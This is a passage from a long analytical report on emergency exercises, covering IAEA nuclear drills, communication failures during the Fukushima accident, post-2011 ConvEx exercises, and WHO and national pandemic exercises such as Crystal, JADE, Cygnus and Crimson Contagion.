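| 18:25 | 10:25 | Japan extends the evacuation to 20 km |
| 14 March, 11:01 | 03:01 | The building around reactor 3 explodes |
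| 15 March, 06:10 | 14 March, 22:10 | The building around reactor 4 explodes |
| 11:00 | 03:00 | Japan tells people between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors |

The IAEA learned of the earthquake from its own seismologists within 90 minutes and was soon in touch with the Japanese ministry responsible for nuclear safety. Less than two hours after Kan's declaration, the IAEA had announced that Fukushima Daiichi was on alert.

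The messages then fell behind events. On 12 March, people around the world saw the first explosion on television. That afternoon, the IAEA could report little more than that Japan had confirmed it and was assessing the core. It was evening before the agency could add that, according to Japan, the explosion had happened outside the steel and concrete containment. On 15 March, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said publicly that the agency did not have all the details and that this limited what it could do. He then flew to Tokyo to ask for better information. In its 2015 report, the IAEA acknowledged that communication with Japan's official contact point had been difficult early on, and said it improved after Amano's visit and the posting of liaison officers to Tokyo.

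Severity ratings added to the confusion. The country where an accident happens assigns its level on the event scale, and each step up represents an accident roughly ten times as severe. Japan provisionally rated the accident at level 3 and then, on 12 March, at level 4. On 15 March, the head of the French nuclear regulator put it at level 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the level of Chernobyl, on 12 April. Provisional ratings are meant to change as the facts come in, but over that month people outside Japan heard official estimates of severity that spanned a factor of at least a thousand.

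Governments also gave different advice to people in the same place. On 16 March, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Americans within 50 miles (80 km) of the plant to leave, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 km and telling those between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors. The American zone was 16 times the area of the Japanese evacuation zone. The commission based its advice on computer calculations that assumed very large releases. On the same day, its chairman told Congress that the pool holding used fuel at reactor 4 had no water left, which later proved wrong. The advice differed partly because the United States was advising a small number of its own citizens, who could leave easily. To clear the same area, Japan would have had to move about 2 million people, many of whom had just lived through an earthquake and tsunami. The IAEA's 2015 report found that such differences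 sometimes caused confusion and concern, and that states generally explained them badly.

### Failures of the channel and failures of the source

Messages in the first days were late mostly because the people reporting did not know what was happening, rather than because they were slow to send what they knew. On the evening of 11 March, a gauge at reactor 1 showed water above the fuel when the fuel was already exposed. Two months later, TEPCO concluded that most of that reactor's fuel had melted by the morning of 12 March. Better communication between Tokyo and Vienna could not have conveyed the fuel's true condition on 11 March, because the operators did not know it.

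Communication also failed within Japan. The government had built an emergency centre about 5 km from the plant, where national, local and company officials were supposed to work together. The earthquake cut its power and most of its communications, and it had no air filters to keep out radioactive particles, so the staff abandoned it on 15 March. Kan had so little information that he flew to the plant by helicopter on the morning of 12 March. That afternoon, his office saw the first explosion on television before TEPCO explained what had happened.

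In other cases, somebody in Japan had useful information but did not pass it to the people who needed it. The government had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where a radioactive cloud would travel. The plant could no longer supply figures for the release, so SPEEDI's operators assumed an amount. The resulting maps could indicate the cloud's likely direction but not the dose. Officials did not use these maps to direct the evacuation and published none until 23 March, although the science ministry had sent predictions to the US military on 14 March. Investigators later disagreed about how much the maps would have helped.

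The clearest failure of notification came on 4 April, when TEPCO began to discharge about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea. The discharge was planned and the Japanese government had approved it, but South Korea complained that it had received no warning. An ordinary message exchange, of the kind practised in ConvEx-2, would have prevented this.

### What the IAEA had no mandate to do

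Much of the public criticism in March 2011 fell on the IAEA, which many people expected to say how bad the accident was and what would happen next. The conventions gave it a smaller role, mainly passing on warnings and requests for help. Under the joint plan of the international organisations, the IAEA also verifies unconfirmed reports, but each state is ultimately responsible for protecting people on its territory.

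The IAEA had no mandate to publish its own forecast of how the accident might develop, assign a severity rating in Japan's place, or tell other governments how far away their citizens should stay. Its Director General, Yukiya Amano, told the Board of Governors on 21 March 2011 that the international emergency arrangements dated from the 1980s and did not suit an age of instant information. Later that year, member states gave the agency a role in forecasting.

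The reason for the restriction was that a forecast from Vienna would have rested on the same poor data and, if wrong, could have led other governments to order needless evacuations or persuaded people to stay in danger. But national regulators, universities and commentators circulated their own forecasts, and the organisation with the widest access to official information was one of the few that could not comment on them.

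No exercise had shown how badly the public would react to this. After Gravelines, the Nuclear Energy Agency had recommended that each organisation comment publicly only on its own area of competence. This rule avoids contradictions when the accident state supplies a steady flow of reliable facts, as the host of an exercise does, but otherwise it leaves the public without an authoritative account.

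### Japan's own drills

After an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers in 1999, Japan's parliament passed a law on nuclear emergencies, and the national government then held a large nuclear drill almost every year. The 2008 drill simulated an accident at Fukushima Daiichi. In October 2010, Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared a mock emergency in a drill that simulated a loss of cooling at the Hamaoka plant, less than five months before he declared a real emergency at Fukushima Daiichi.

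The Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission, which reported in July 2012, found that these drills had not assumed a severe accident or a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster, and that they had become a formality as they grew in scale. This is an example of ritualization, the drift towards exercises that no longer expose weaknesses. The commission also surveyed evacuees and found that fewer than 15% had ever taken part in a nuclear evacuation drill, and that only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the government ordered evacuation within 3 km of the plant.

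Officials had chances to rehearse a more serious accident. An earthquake damaged a nuclear plant in Niigata Prefecture in 2007, and in 2010 the prefecture planned a drill in which an earthquake caused a nuclear accident. The national regulator advised against this scenario because it might alarm residents, so the prefecture replaced the earthquake with heavy snow. Japan's emergency planning zones reached only 8 to 10 km from a plant. Newer IAEA standards prompted a review of these zones in 2006, but the regulator resisted changing them, again partly because it feared worrying the public.

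The IAEA's 2015 report reached similar conclusions. It found that Japan had separate arrangements for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, and nothing to coordinate them if both happened at once. TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents did not cover the loss of power and cooling at several reactors, so the plant's operators had no appropriate training for it and had not taken part in relevant exercises.

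Japanese specialists could draw on international experience. Yamamoto (2007), in *Study on IAEA International Emergency Response Exercise ConvEx-3*, examined the Cernavodă exercise for Japan's nuclear emergency training centre and considered its methods especially useful for improving the evaluation of national and local drills. Better evaluation shows how well people handled the accident in the scenario, but it does little to correct a scenario that is too mild.

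### Whether the exercises failed

Routine alerting, which international exercises had tested most often over the previous ten years, worked in March 2011. The parts of the response that broke down had hardly been tested, so the accident does not show that the exercises had failed.

The evidence partly supports this reply. TEPCO reported the loss of power within minutes, whereas authorities in 2003 had expected such a report to take two hours. The IAEA reached the Japanese authorities on the first afternoon and passed on what it learned. There was no silence like the one after Chernobyl. But 2011 was an easy test of alerting. The earthquake was on live television, and it struck on a Friday afternoon in Tokyo, shortly before the working day began in Vienna. The IAEA already knew that contact points responded better in office hours. The accident is therefore weak evidence of how the system would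 have handled a less visible failure at night in a country with one of the weak contact points.

The other half of the reply is less convincing, because some of the failures in 2011 had already appeared in published findings. The clearest example is public information, which evaluators found uncoordinated in 2001 and which broke down again in 2011, although the IAEA had asked for clearer procedures in its 2008 review. Authorities had known since 2003 that they had no agreed times for notification. The Gravelines evaluation had noted that hardly anyone practised coordinating measures across borders, and in 2011 governments issued conflicting advice. In these cases the exercises had revealed the problems, but states and agencies failed to make good use of the results.

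The other concerns recorded after Laguna Verde turned out to matter in different degrees:

- The IAEA wanted more drills of wider scope. The authorities resisted more frequent full-scale exercises, and none took place between July 2008 and the accident. The wider scope they had in mind was mainly terrorism and other malicious acts, which would have done little to prepare anyone for an earthquake that also destroyed roads, power lines and an emergency centre.
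- The authorities had recognised that lessons spread too slowly. Yamamoto's study shows that some of them did reach Japan, but the severity of Japan's own scenarios did not change.
- Nobody had settled who would pay for international assistance. This hardly mattered in 2011, because Japan was a rich country and took most of its foreign help directly from other governments.
- A new web platform was ready for testing in 2009 but had not replaced the old site by March 2011. The old site could still carry messages, and a better one would not have given Japan more to put in them.

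Duration was a weakness that no exercise could easily have revealed. The longest exercise had lasted 43 hours, but the IAEA's emergency centre stayed in full response mode for 54 days after the Fukushima accident, about 30 times as long.

International exercises such as ConvEx could not have prevented other failures, including a faulty water gauge, a Japanese emergency centre unprotected from radiation and a prefecture that had not rehearsed for an earthquake. Japan's government and TEPCO were responsible for these, and better domestic drills might have exposed at least the last two. But the international organisers could have tested how the system copes when the country where the accident happens does not know what is happening. They would only have had to give the host country's regulator false readings, or none, and observe what it reported to the IAEA in Vienna.

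## Nuclear accident exercises since Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA took on the task of assessing nuclear accidents and forecasting their course, which it calls "assessment and prognosis". States began to post and read alerts on a single website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The international organisations revised their joint plan, including how they coordinate public statements.

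All three got their first full-scale test in Morocco in November 2013. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) contains a message log and evaluations from 18 countries and eight organisations.

### The search for a host

The IAEA originally planned this exercise for 2012. In July 2010 it invited offers to host, and in February 2011 it wrote to Korea and China to encourage them to make one. After the accident it postponed the exercise to 2013. In July 2011 Morocco, which has no nuclear power plants, offered to host. That November the IAEA faxed all competent authorities, asking states with nuclear power programmes to reconsider hosting. None of those states had made an offer by the March 2012 deadline, so the IAEA accepted Morocco's.

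The IAEA does not explain why these states held back from hosting. Many were reviewing the safety of their own reactors, and some governments may not have wanted to simulate a disaster at home so soon after a real one. Hosting is also a burden, since the host must assign at least one person to the preparations for a year. Because these states held back, the first full-scale exercise after Fukushima did not involve a nuclear power plant. Slovenia, which has one, found it "definitely less useful" than simulating a large accident at a plant would have been.

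In Morocco's scenario, a bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at seven in the morning in the port of Tangier Med, killing 38 people. Six ships left without permission, bound for ports as far away as Iceland and Chile. A fictional terrorist group threatened further attacks, and a second radioactive bomb went off in Marrakesh that evening. The 58 participating states knew the date of the exercise but not the starting time. Thirty-four had signed up mainly to exchange messages, while the other 24 also tested parts of their own emergency systems.

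### How long messages took

The organisers expected Morocco to notify the IAEA an hour after the first explosion. Its message arrived 80 minutes after the explosion, and the IAEA took another 26 minutes to publish it on USIE, so other countries could read an official account after 106 minutes. That was within the two hours that most authorities had wanted in 2003 for accidents at nuclear installations. In the scenario, however, the news media had shown pictures of the explosion within minutes.

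After that, the delay depended on how Morocco sent its information. It submitted four reports on USIE's standard form, and the IAEA published each in 15 to 39 minutes. Thirteen documents sent by email took between 12 minutes and almost three and a half hours to appear. Seven of them, including the terrorists' threat to attack other cities, took more than two hours.

The IAEA received another 25 emails that it did not post in their original form but could use in its own summaries. One of these, at 17:24, confirmed radiation in the old city of Marrakesh. Morocco's formal report of the radioactive source there did not appear on USIE until 21:00, 13 minutes before its report that a bomb had exploded.

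The Moroccan team that dealt with the IAEA had to translate messages and get them approved, and at times it could not keep up. When the team used email and telephone calls instead of the USIE forms, messages took longer to pass on and were harder to trace. The evaluators recommended that participants always use the real emergency channels in exercises so that those channels are tested.

The IAEA rated its communication with member states as satisfactory but admitted that some might have experienced it differently. France, for example, reported long periods without any information and said the lack of technical detail would have made it difficult to advise French citizens in Morocco.

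### The first test of forecasting

The IAEA produced assessments but often distributed them late. Sometimes it was waiting for data or had received the data through the wrong channel, and its own procedure for releasing assessments added to the delay.

Delays in the IAEA's assessment matter because governments rely on it. Of the nine countries that told the evaluators how they made decisions, most had used the assessment to decide how to protect people, and most would wait no more than six hours for official information before acting on what they had. If an assessment took longer than that, governments could give conflicting advice, as they did in 2011.

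A mistake in the preparations also affected the forecasts. The organisers had agreed to use recorded weather for Tangier, but in the last days before the exercise Morocco asked the French weather service to change the scenario. In the controllers' guide, the radioactive cloud drifted north-east from Tangier, but on the official USIE maps it drifted north-west from Ceuta, a Spanish city on the same coast. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, objected strongly.

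The evaluators treated this as a planning error and asked that controllers be warned of such changes in future. But conflicting information is normal in a real emergency. Japan's evaluators wrote that early information is "insufficient and inaccurate", and that exercises must recreate this to remain effective. The 14 final recommendations do not include this advice.

### Requests for help

Morocco's first request, for medical help, reached the IAEA at 11:04. The agency forwarded it to all contact points at 11:47, and Belarus and India replied with offers 19 minutes later. Ten states eventually offered medical help. The IAEA took five hours to forward a later request for forensic help, which produced no offers, and it never forwarded another to check airport passengers for radiation. It concluded that it should divide assistance into smaller packages, because the process took too long when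 priorities were changing.

The quick offers are weak evidence of how fast help would arrive, since nobody had to travel. NATO's Euro-Atlantic Disaster Response Coordination Centre pointed out that countries take much longer to offer and accept assistance in a real emergency.

### Who was missing

Some countries could hardly take part. Jamaica's contact points could not log in to USIE, and the country received only one message, through its diplomatic mission in Geneva. Ethiopia reported faulty fax machines and an unreliable internet connection. At Morocco's health ministry, the focal point for the International Health Regulations could read messages only on a desktop computer, so WHO staff had to phone to say they had sent one.

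Other problems were legal or organisational. Europol, the European Union's police agency, could receive information from the IAEA but could not share non-public information in return, because the two had no cooperation agreement. WHO tried without success to activate a joint working group on air and sea transport. WHO said ICAO had withdrawn from the exercise for lack of resources, while ICAO said it would have welcomed a much earlier request.

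Participants also had competing demands on their time. France took part only on the first day. Luxembourg's radiation authorities could not persuade the main national agencies to join because the country had already held a large nuclear exercise that year. WHO's communications department was busy with real emergencies and could not help write joint press releases.

These absences make the overall grades hard to interpret. Participants assessed themselves, mostly as "satisfactory" or "excellent", and only 17 of the 26 evaluations covered how well the participant had met the objectives. The finding that coordination of public information had improved significantly since 2008 is plausible, but the test was fairly easy because WHO's press officers were absent and no real journalists took part.

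The evaluators found that the exchange of information had improved since the exercises of 2005 and 2008, but saw "not much improvement (if any)" in consultation between countries, particularly neighbours, on how to protect people. Of the nine countries that answered the extra questions, only one had contacted its neighbours about this.

### Hungary, the Emirates and Romania

The IAEA has held three more full-scale exercises, all of them simulating accidents at nuclear power plants.

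| Year and host | Simulated emergency | Length | Participants | New elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Morocco | Two radioactive bombs | 25 hours | 58 states, 9 organisations | Terrorism, IAEA forecasting, injects for individual countries |
| 2017, Hungary | Accident at the Paks plant | 36 hours | 82 states, 10 organisations | None named in the IAEA's closing statement |
| 2021, United Arab Emirates | Accident at the Barakah plant | 36 hours | 77 states, 12 organisations | Simulated social media, a foreign field team, laboratories in many countries |
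| 2025, Romania | Accident at the Cernavodă plant | 36 hours | More than 75 states, 10 organisations | Joint planning with neighbours, physical and cyber security threats |

The exercise in Hungary was the first full-scale rehearsal of a reactor accident since Fukushima six years earlier. It began at 4:30 a.m. and involved more than 100 IAEA staff, according to PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk. The IAEA's *Large-scale International Exercise Evaluating Response to a Nuclear Emergency Concludes* (2017) lists the decisions states had to practise, including those on trade and border crossings, but does not describe how well the states did.

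In the Emirates, experts from France, South Korea, the United States and the IAEA measured radiation around the plant and sent their readings during the exercise. The IAEA (2021) reported that 111 laboratories around the world then analysed the results. According to its annual report, which gives the number as 112, the analysis also tested whether laboratories could transmit their findings quickly. Participants practised answering the public on a simulated social media site.

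Romania's exercise, on 24 and 25 June 2025, followed the evaluators' 2013 advice most closely. The evaluators had wanted neighbouring countries to agree on procedures for consulting each other, and the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes how Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated protective measures with Romania. They had also asked for exercises to include security threats more often, and the Romanian scenario included physical and cyber threats. They had suggested lengthening the exercises to several days, but Romania's lasted 36 hours, less than the 43 hours of the 2008 exercise in Mexico.

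Field teams also came to Romania to measure radiation from the ground and the air. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI (2025), says they came from seven countries, including Lithuania. A later IAEA report (2025) adds Israel as an eighth.

Six of the eight countries that sent field teams in 2025 had practised the same work at the same plant in October 2023, when Romania hosted a smaller international exercise alongside a national one that took 11 months to organise. A Romanian official quoted in the IAEA's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness* said the hardest part was keeping players to the agreed procedures, "with little room for improvisation". Such practice is useful, but the 2025 exercise is weak evidence of how the teams would manage in a country they did not know, or how quickly they could get there, because their work was part of a workshop planned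 in advance.

The number of possible helpers is also limited. Parties to the assistance convention must tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could provide, within the limits of their capabilities. In 2013 the evaluators urged more states to register these resources in the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network. By the end of 2024, only 43 of the 129 parties had registered any.

### Whether contact points answer

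Communications checks produced worse results than the large exercises would suggest. The IAEA reported in its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* that 42% of emergency contact points confirmed test messages in 2024, down from 51% in 2023. In 2005 the agency thought a limited number of contact points caused most of the trouble, but the problem is probably wider now that fewer than half confirm messages.

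The share of countries that would miss a real alert could be lower than 58%, because a country can have several contact points and some officials may read a test message without confirming it. The average doesn't show whether the offices that didn't reply are in countries with reactors. Still, the IAEA has no evidence that an office that ignores tests would respond at night.

For the mid-level exercises, ConvEx-2, the IAEA usually reports how many states took part rather than a response rate. In March 2020, when many officials were working from home because of COVID-19, 17 states practised asking for help and 18 practised giving it, according to World Nuclear News' *Pandemic adds to emergency exercise complexity*. A year later the figures were 18 and 29, a record for that exercise, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and response*. States choose to join these exercises,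 so the numbers are a better measure of their interest than of their reliability.

The content of the mid-level exercises has changed more clearly. The IAEA now has a version for assessment and prognosis, which it ran four times in the year to mid-2025. Other versions cover public information. In February 2025, participants from 28 countries responded to a fictional accident at the Tihange plant in Belgium while organisers spread false radiation reports and fake pictures on a simulated social media site. According to the IAEA's *Countering Nuclear Misinformation and Maintaining Public Trust*, participants issued more than 90 press statements in eight hours. This shows that they could work fast, but not whether their statements were consistent.

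### Recurring weaknesses

The longest-documented weakness is that neighbouring countries fail to consult each other before deciding how to protect people. Evaluators noted it at Gravelines in 2001 and again in Morocco in 2013. The IAEA did not make such consultation a central part of a full-scale exercise until 2025, when only two of Romania's five neighbours coordinated their protective measures in this way.

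Slow reporting also persists. After the competent authorities met in June 2024, the IAEA was still working with them to ensure they informed it and the public promptly. The organisations used to reissue their joint plan every two years, but in March 2025 they were still revising the 2017 edition.

Public information has probably improved most, and the organisations now also practise it separately. In October 2024, for example, ten of them tested how they would inform the public in an emergency.

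It is harder to judge whether messages now travel faster than they did in Morocco, because the IAEA's closing statements on the exercises of 2017, 2021 and 2025 describe the participants and scenarios but give no message times or grades. In each statement, the IAEA promised a fuller report on good practices and areas for improvement, and it intended the 2025 report to guide preparations for its conference on nuclear emergencies in Riyadh that December. Outsiders need the detail in such reports to tell whether the IAEA has fixed a fault or only added it to the scenario. The 2013 report includes this detail but is labelled "limited distribution", and the 2008 report was behind a login. Cernavodă would allow an especially good comparison, because it hosted full-scale exercises in both 2005 and 2025.

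The IAEA also required hosts of the 2013 exercise to guarantee that they intended to keep communicating with the agency throughout. A full-scale exercise under this rule cannot test what happens when the affected country stops communicating. On 2 March 2026, after military attacks on Iran, the IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that its emergency centre was gathering information despite "limitations in communications caused by the conflict".

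## Disease outbreak exercises before COVID-19

The International Health Regulations set three deadlines in hours for outbreaks, whereas the nuclear conventions set none for reporting an accident. The exercises that WHO and governments held before COVID-19 hardly tested whether countries could meet the outbreak deadlines.

### The reporting deadlines

National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event after they learn of it. They ask whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. Four diseases, including smallpox, are always notifiable.

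The country has 24 hours from the end of the assessment to notify WHO through its focal point. The third deadline applies when WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a news report, and asks the country to verify it. The country must send a first reply within 24 hours.

Suppose a hospital's report reaches a health ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday. The ministry must finish its assessment by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and notify WHO by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If WHO reads about the outbreak online and writes to the ministry at noon on Monday, the ministry must send a first reply by noon on Tuesday, almost two days before the Thursday deadline.

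The first deadline does not cover the days or weeks before a clinic recognises a new disease. The second is hard to enforce because WHO cannot see when a ministry finished its assessment. The third is the easiest to time in an exercise because it is the only one that starts with an action by WHO.

### How WHO checks countries' readiness

WHO's monitoring framework has four parts. Countries must assess their own capacities every year, while outside evaluations, exercises and reviews after real events are voluntary. In the outside evaluation, called a Joint External Evaluation, experts examine 19 technical areas, including laws, laboratories and border posts, according to the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *JEE Fact Sheet*.

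Self-assessments can be too generous. Of the countries in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region that experts visited to check their readiness for Ebola, 84% had reported having emergency arrangements at points of entry, but the experts judged that only 30% had them. Even careful visitors mostly see plans, equipment and staff lists. An exercise can show whether staff are able to use the plan, and a review after a real outbreak can show whether they used it.

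### Crystal in the Western Pacific

WHO's office for the Western Pacific has tested its region's focal points almost every year since 2008 in an exercise called Crystal. It skipped 2009, when the same people were dealing with a real influenza pandemic. Ailan Li, the office's emergency director, explained in WHO's *Exercise Crystal* that the name was chosen because crystals are "valuable and transparent, just like good IHR communication".

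The players are the officials who would report a real outbreak, and they take part from their own countries. WHO sends them news of an invented outbreak. They have to decide whether it is notifiable, email WHO, and supply facts for a notice on the protected website WHO uses to inform other countries. To consult another ministry, they can write to a WHO employee playing the part of that ministry. According to WHO's *What would you do if faced with “cat flu”?*, the 2017 outbreak was an influenza that spread from cats to people, and the organisers wanted to know whether health officials could reach their animal health counterparts.

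The table leaves out 2014, when only members of a food safety network took part. WHO invited 27 countries up to 2015, and 37 countries and areas from 2016.

| Year | Invented event | Taking part | Reached by phone | Notified WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Severe respiratory illness | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| 2012 | Influenza-like illness | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| 2013 | Severe respiratory illness | 23 | 15 | 18 |
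| 2015 | New influenza | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| 2016 | New coronavirus | 28 | 8 | 22 |
| 2017 | New influenza in cats and people | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| 2018 | Deliberate release of a bacterium | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| 2019 | New influenza | 14 | No data | 14 |

Notification clearly improved, but the phone results did not improve steadily and were worst in the year of the invented coronavirus. Over the nine comparable rounds from 2008 to 2018, WHO reached 147 of 220 participants by phone, or 67%. Email worked for every participant in all but two rounds. These figures somewhat overstate how well the registered contact details worked, because WHO counted a country as reachable even if it had to use other details.

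They also leave out countries that did not take part. The perfect notification score in 2019 came from 14 of the 37 countries invited. At least five countries stayed away that year because they were fighting measles. An office too busy for an exercise may also be too busy to report a second outbreak promptly.

### JADE in Europe

WHO's European office copied the method in November 2018, in an exercise called JADE (Joint Assessment and Detection of Events). Twenty-seven countries responded to a fictional listeria outbreak from contaminated tomatoes. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Exercise JADE 2018 Report* (2019) records that 20 of the 21 countries that submitted an assessment decided to notify. When the organisers phoned countries that had not acknowledged the first message, they found that many registered numbers and email addresses did not work, and that some numbers led to a switchboard.

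A year later, 46 of the region's 55 states took part. Each played for five hours on one of three days. The organisers sent the first message a week in advance, and further emails described a scenario covering about six weeks. Cats fell ill, then schoolchildren. A laboratory identified a new virus, a flight approached the capital with two sick passengers, and finally the Director-General of WHO declared an international emergency. Players had to assess the outbreak, name their veterinary counterpart, correct deliberate mistakes in a draft WHO notice and list the airports where the flight could land.

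All 46 countries concluded that they had to notify WHO, but 29% of the notifications initially lacked a risk assessment and many went to the wrong address, according to the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Exercise JADE 2019 Report* (2020). WHO staff had decided to guide players to the right address and prompt them for missing assessments, so the exercise worked better as training than as a test. Most players did not immediately know that a country in doubt can consult WHO confidentially before deciding whether to notify.

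Contact details were again out of date, and six countries corrected theirs. After the 2018 exercise, WHO had advised focal points to replace officials' personal email addresses with an office address, because a personal address stops working when its owner changes jobs. None of the countries that took part in both years had done so by the second exercise.

The published results of Crystal and JADE record whether a country notified WHO, but not how long it took. JADE could not have tested the real deadlines because it compressed six weeks of events into an afternoon. It could show that an official knows when to notify WHO, but not whether a minister would approve the message within 24 hours, particularly if it might ruin the country's tourist season. Players suggested adding real phone calls and fake news.

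### Alice and Cygnus in the United Kingdom

National exercises tested what happens after the message arrives, when someone has to give orders and pay for the response. The United Kingdom held two important exercises in 2016.

The first, Exercise Alice, took place in February. Its scenario began with three hospital patients infected with MERS, a coronavirus that had caused a large outbreak in South Korea the year before. It grew to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. Officials debated whether to isolate contacts by request or by force, and whether they had the legal power to restrict people's movement. They drew up 12 actions, including a paper on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation.

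Exercise Cygnus, from 18 to 20 October, was much larger. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils in each area. Most worked from their usual offices and communicated by phone and email. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. A vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

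Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which the agency completed in 2017, judged the command structure to be sound. It found the country's plans, policies and capability "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Several of its 22 lessons concerned authority:

- The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of decisions such as releasing the stockpile of Relenza, an antiviral drug. The exercise itself was partly to blame, because the planners had not scheduled the usual meetings of the four health ministers.
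- Officials considered "population triage", under which hospitals would treat the patients most likely to benefit. Afterwards they still had to work out who could order it, and whether that decision was national or local.
- Hospitals planned to move patients into social care, but nobody was sure which of two departments should report how many places were free. Private companies owned much of the capacity, and local officials could not get an accurate count.
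- Money for extra care places was not ready. The evaluators suggested setting aside funds that the health service could spend quickly.

Information also failed to reach COBR in a usable form. Local reports described anything from a situation under control to near catastrophe, and the department that had to combine them was overwhelmed. Local planners used at least three sets of figures, all drawn from the same data. Only eight of the 42 local forums took part, so a real pandemic would have produced about five times as many reports.

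Cygnus was fairly demanding, but it began in week seven of the pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so participants didn't have to try to stop it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that no exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

### What the British government had done by the end of 2019

The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and took action on each, though it could have done so while finishing few of them. One clear result was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill. Ministers told Parliament that this gave them legislation ready to adapt, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). Officials also reviewed the "sleeping contracts" under which researchers would start work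 as soon as a pandemic began, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

Progress on the rest was slow. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza without mentioning the main conclusion of Cygnus. It asked for work on whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home, and on "more radical measures" to slow a virus. The committee never met again. In March 2017 officials set up a board to carry out the work, but the board left both subjects out of its plan.

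The board was meant to finish everything by early 2018. That April, ministers reported that there was more to do and set out another year of work. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry he had been reassured "because there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". A year earlier, the official in charge of emergency planning had warned that the programme lacked resources.

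The results of Alice were worse. The health department did not assign anyone to carry out the exercise's 12 actions. It partly completed some of them, but not the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. Councils could not make up for this because their national association did not learn about Alice until 2022.

### Crimson Contagion in the United States

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion as a series of events from January to August 2019, ending with a four-day functional exercise. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, travellers brought a new H7N9 influenza virus from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The functional exercise began 47 days later in the scenario, with forecasts of 110 million people ill and 586,000 dead.

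The department's draft after-action report of October 2019 described confusion over who was in charge. The health department was supposed to lead, but the laws giving it that role were inadequate and sometimes conflicted. Participants were unsure how the department would divide the work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which normally runs disaster response. States sent requests for supplies to different parts of the government because they did not know the correct procedure.

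The department also lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic, and states did not know whether they could spend existing federal grants on the response. Officials disagreed or were unsure about how to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. Even with clear orders, American factories could not have made enough masks and ventilators.

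Little of this had changed by the end of the year, only about two months after the report. President Trump had signed an order in September 2019 to modernise influenza vaccine production, but it did not settle who would lead, who would pay or where the masks would come from.

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exposed similar faults because participants in both had to seek decisions from one another. Officials in JADE answered messages, which would not show them that two departments each expected the other to act. But both national exercises began weeks into a pandemic, and JADE's scenario ended soon after the declaration of an emergency, so governments got little practice for the period in between, when they have to decide how much to disrupt normal life because of a disease that has hardly reached them.

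### Whether health exercises improve performance

Researchers have reasonable evidence that exercises find gaps in plans and make participants feel better prepared. They know much less about whether participants then do better in an emergency. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 86 studies in 2017, about three quarters of them American. Only a few reported any long-term effect on how people did their jobs or responded to real events, so it was unclear whether the immediate gains lasted.

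A later search had a narrower aim but still found few strong studies. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on how public health agencies should design exercises. Only 15 studies met their criteria, and ten of those each described a single exercise. The evidence was usually a survey of participants or the reflections of the exercise's designers. Only six studies reported enough information to meet more than half of the items on the reviewers' quality checklist.

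Such studies are weak because people who have spent a day on an exercise tend to say it was useful, and its designers have an interest in agreeing. Without a comparison group, researchers also cannot separate the effect of the exercise from that of new staff, extra money or a recent real outbreak. A few studies did more than this. For example, Chambers and colleagues report that So and colleagues, in a 2019 study of a virtual tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children, used independent evaluators and surveyed participants again after one and six months. That can show whether people remember what they learned, but not whether they would respond faster.

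A more positive review of 29 articles, which Ghanawi summarises in *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness*, called exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response. It also called for more rigorous evaluation, so its conclusion about response is hard to accept at face value.

Crystal provides better data than most programmes because WHO has measured some of the same things year after year. The rise in notifications after 2011 suggests that practice helped, but WHO's training and written guidance over the same period could also explain it, or players may have learned what the exercise required. WHO could cheaply test whether practice helps by sending unannounced verification requests to all focal points and comparing the reply times of countries that had recently taken part with those of countries that had not. Countries that choose to take part may already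 be better organised, so the fairest comparison would assign countries to earlier or later rounds at random.

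## COVID-19 as a test, and the exercises held since

On 1 January 2020, WHO sent China a real verification request about a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, less than two days after the 24-hour deadline for a first reply. Other delays that month were longer, and most happened because people decided to withhold information or to wait for more of it.

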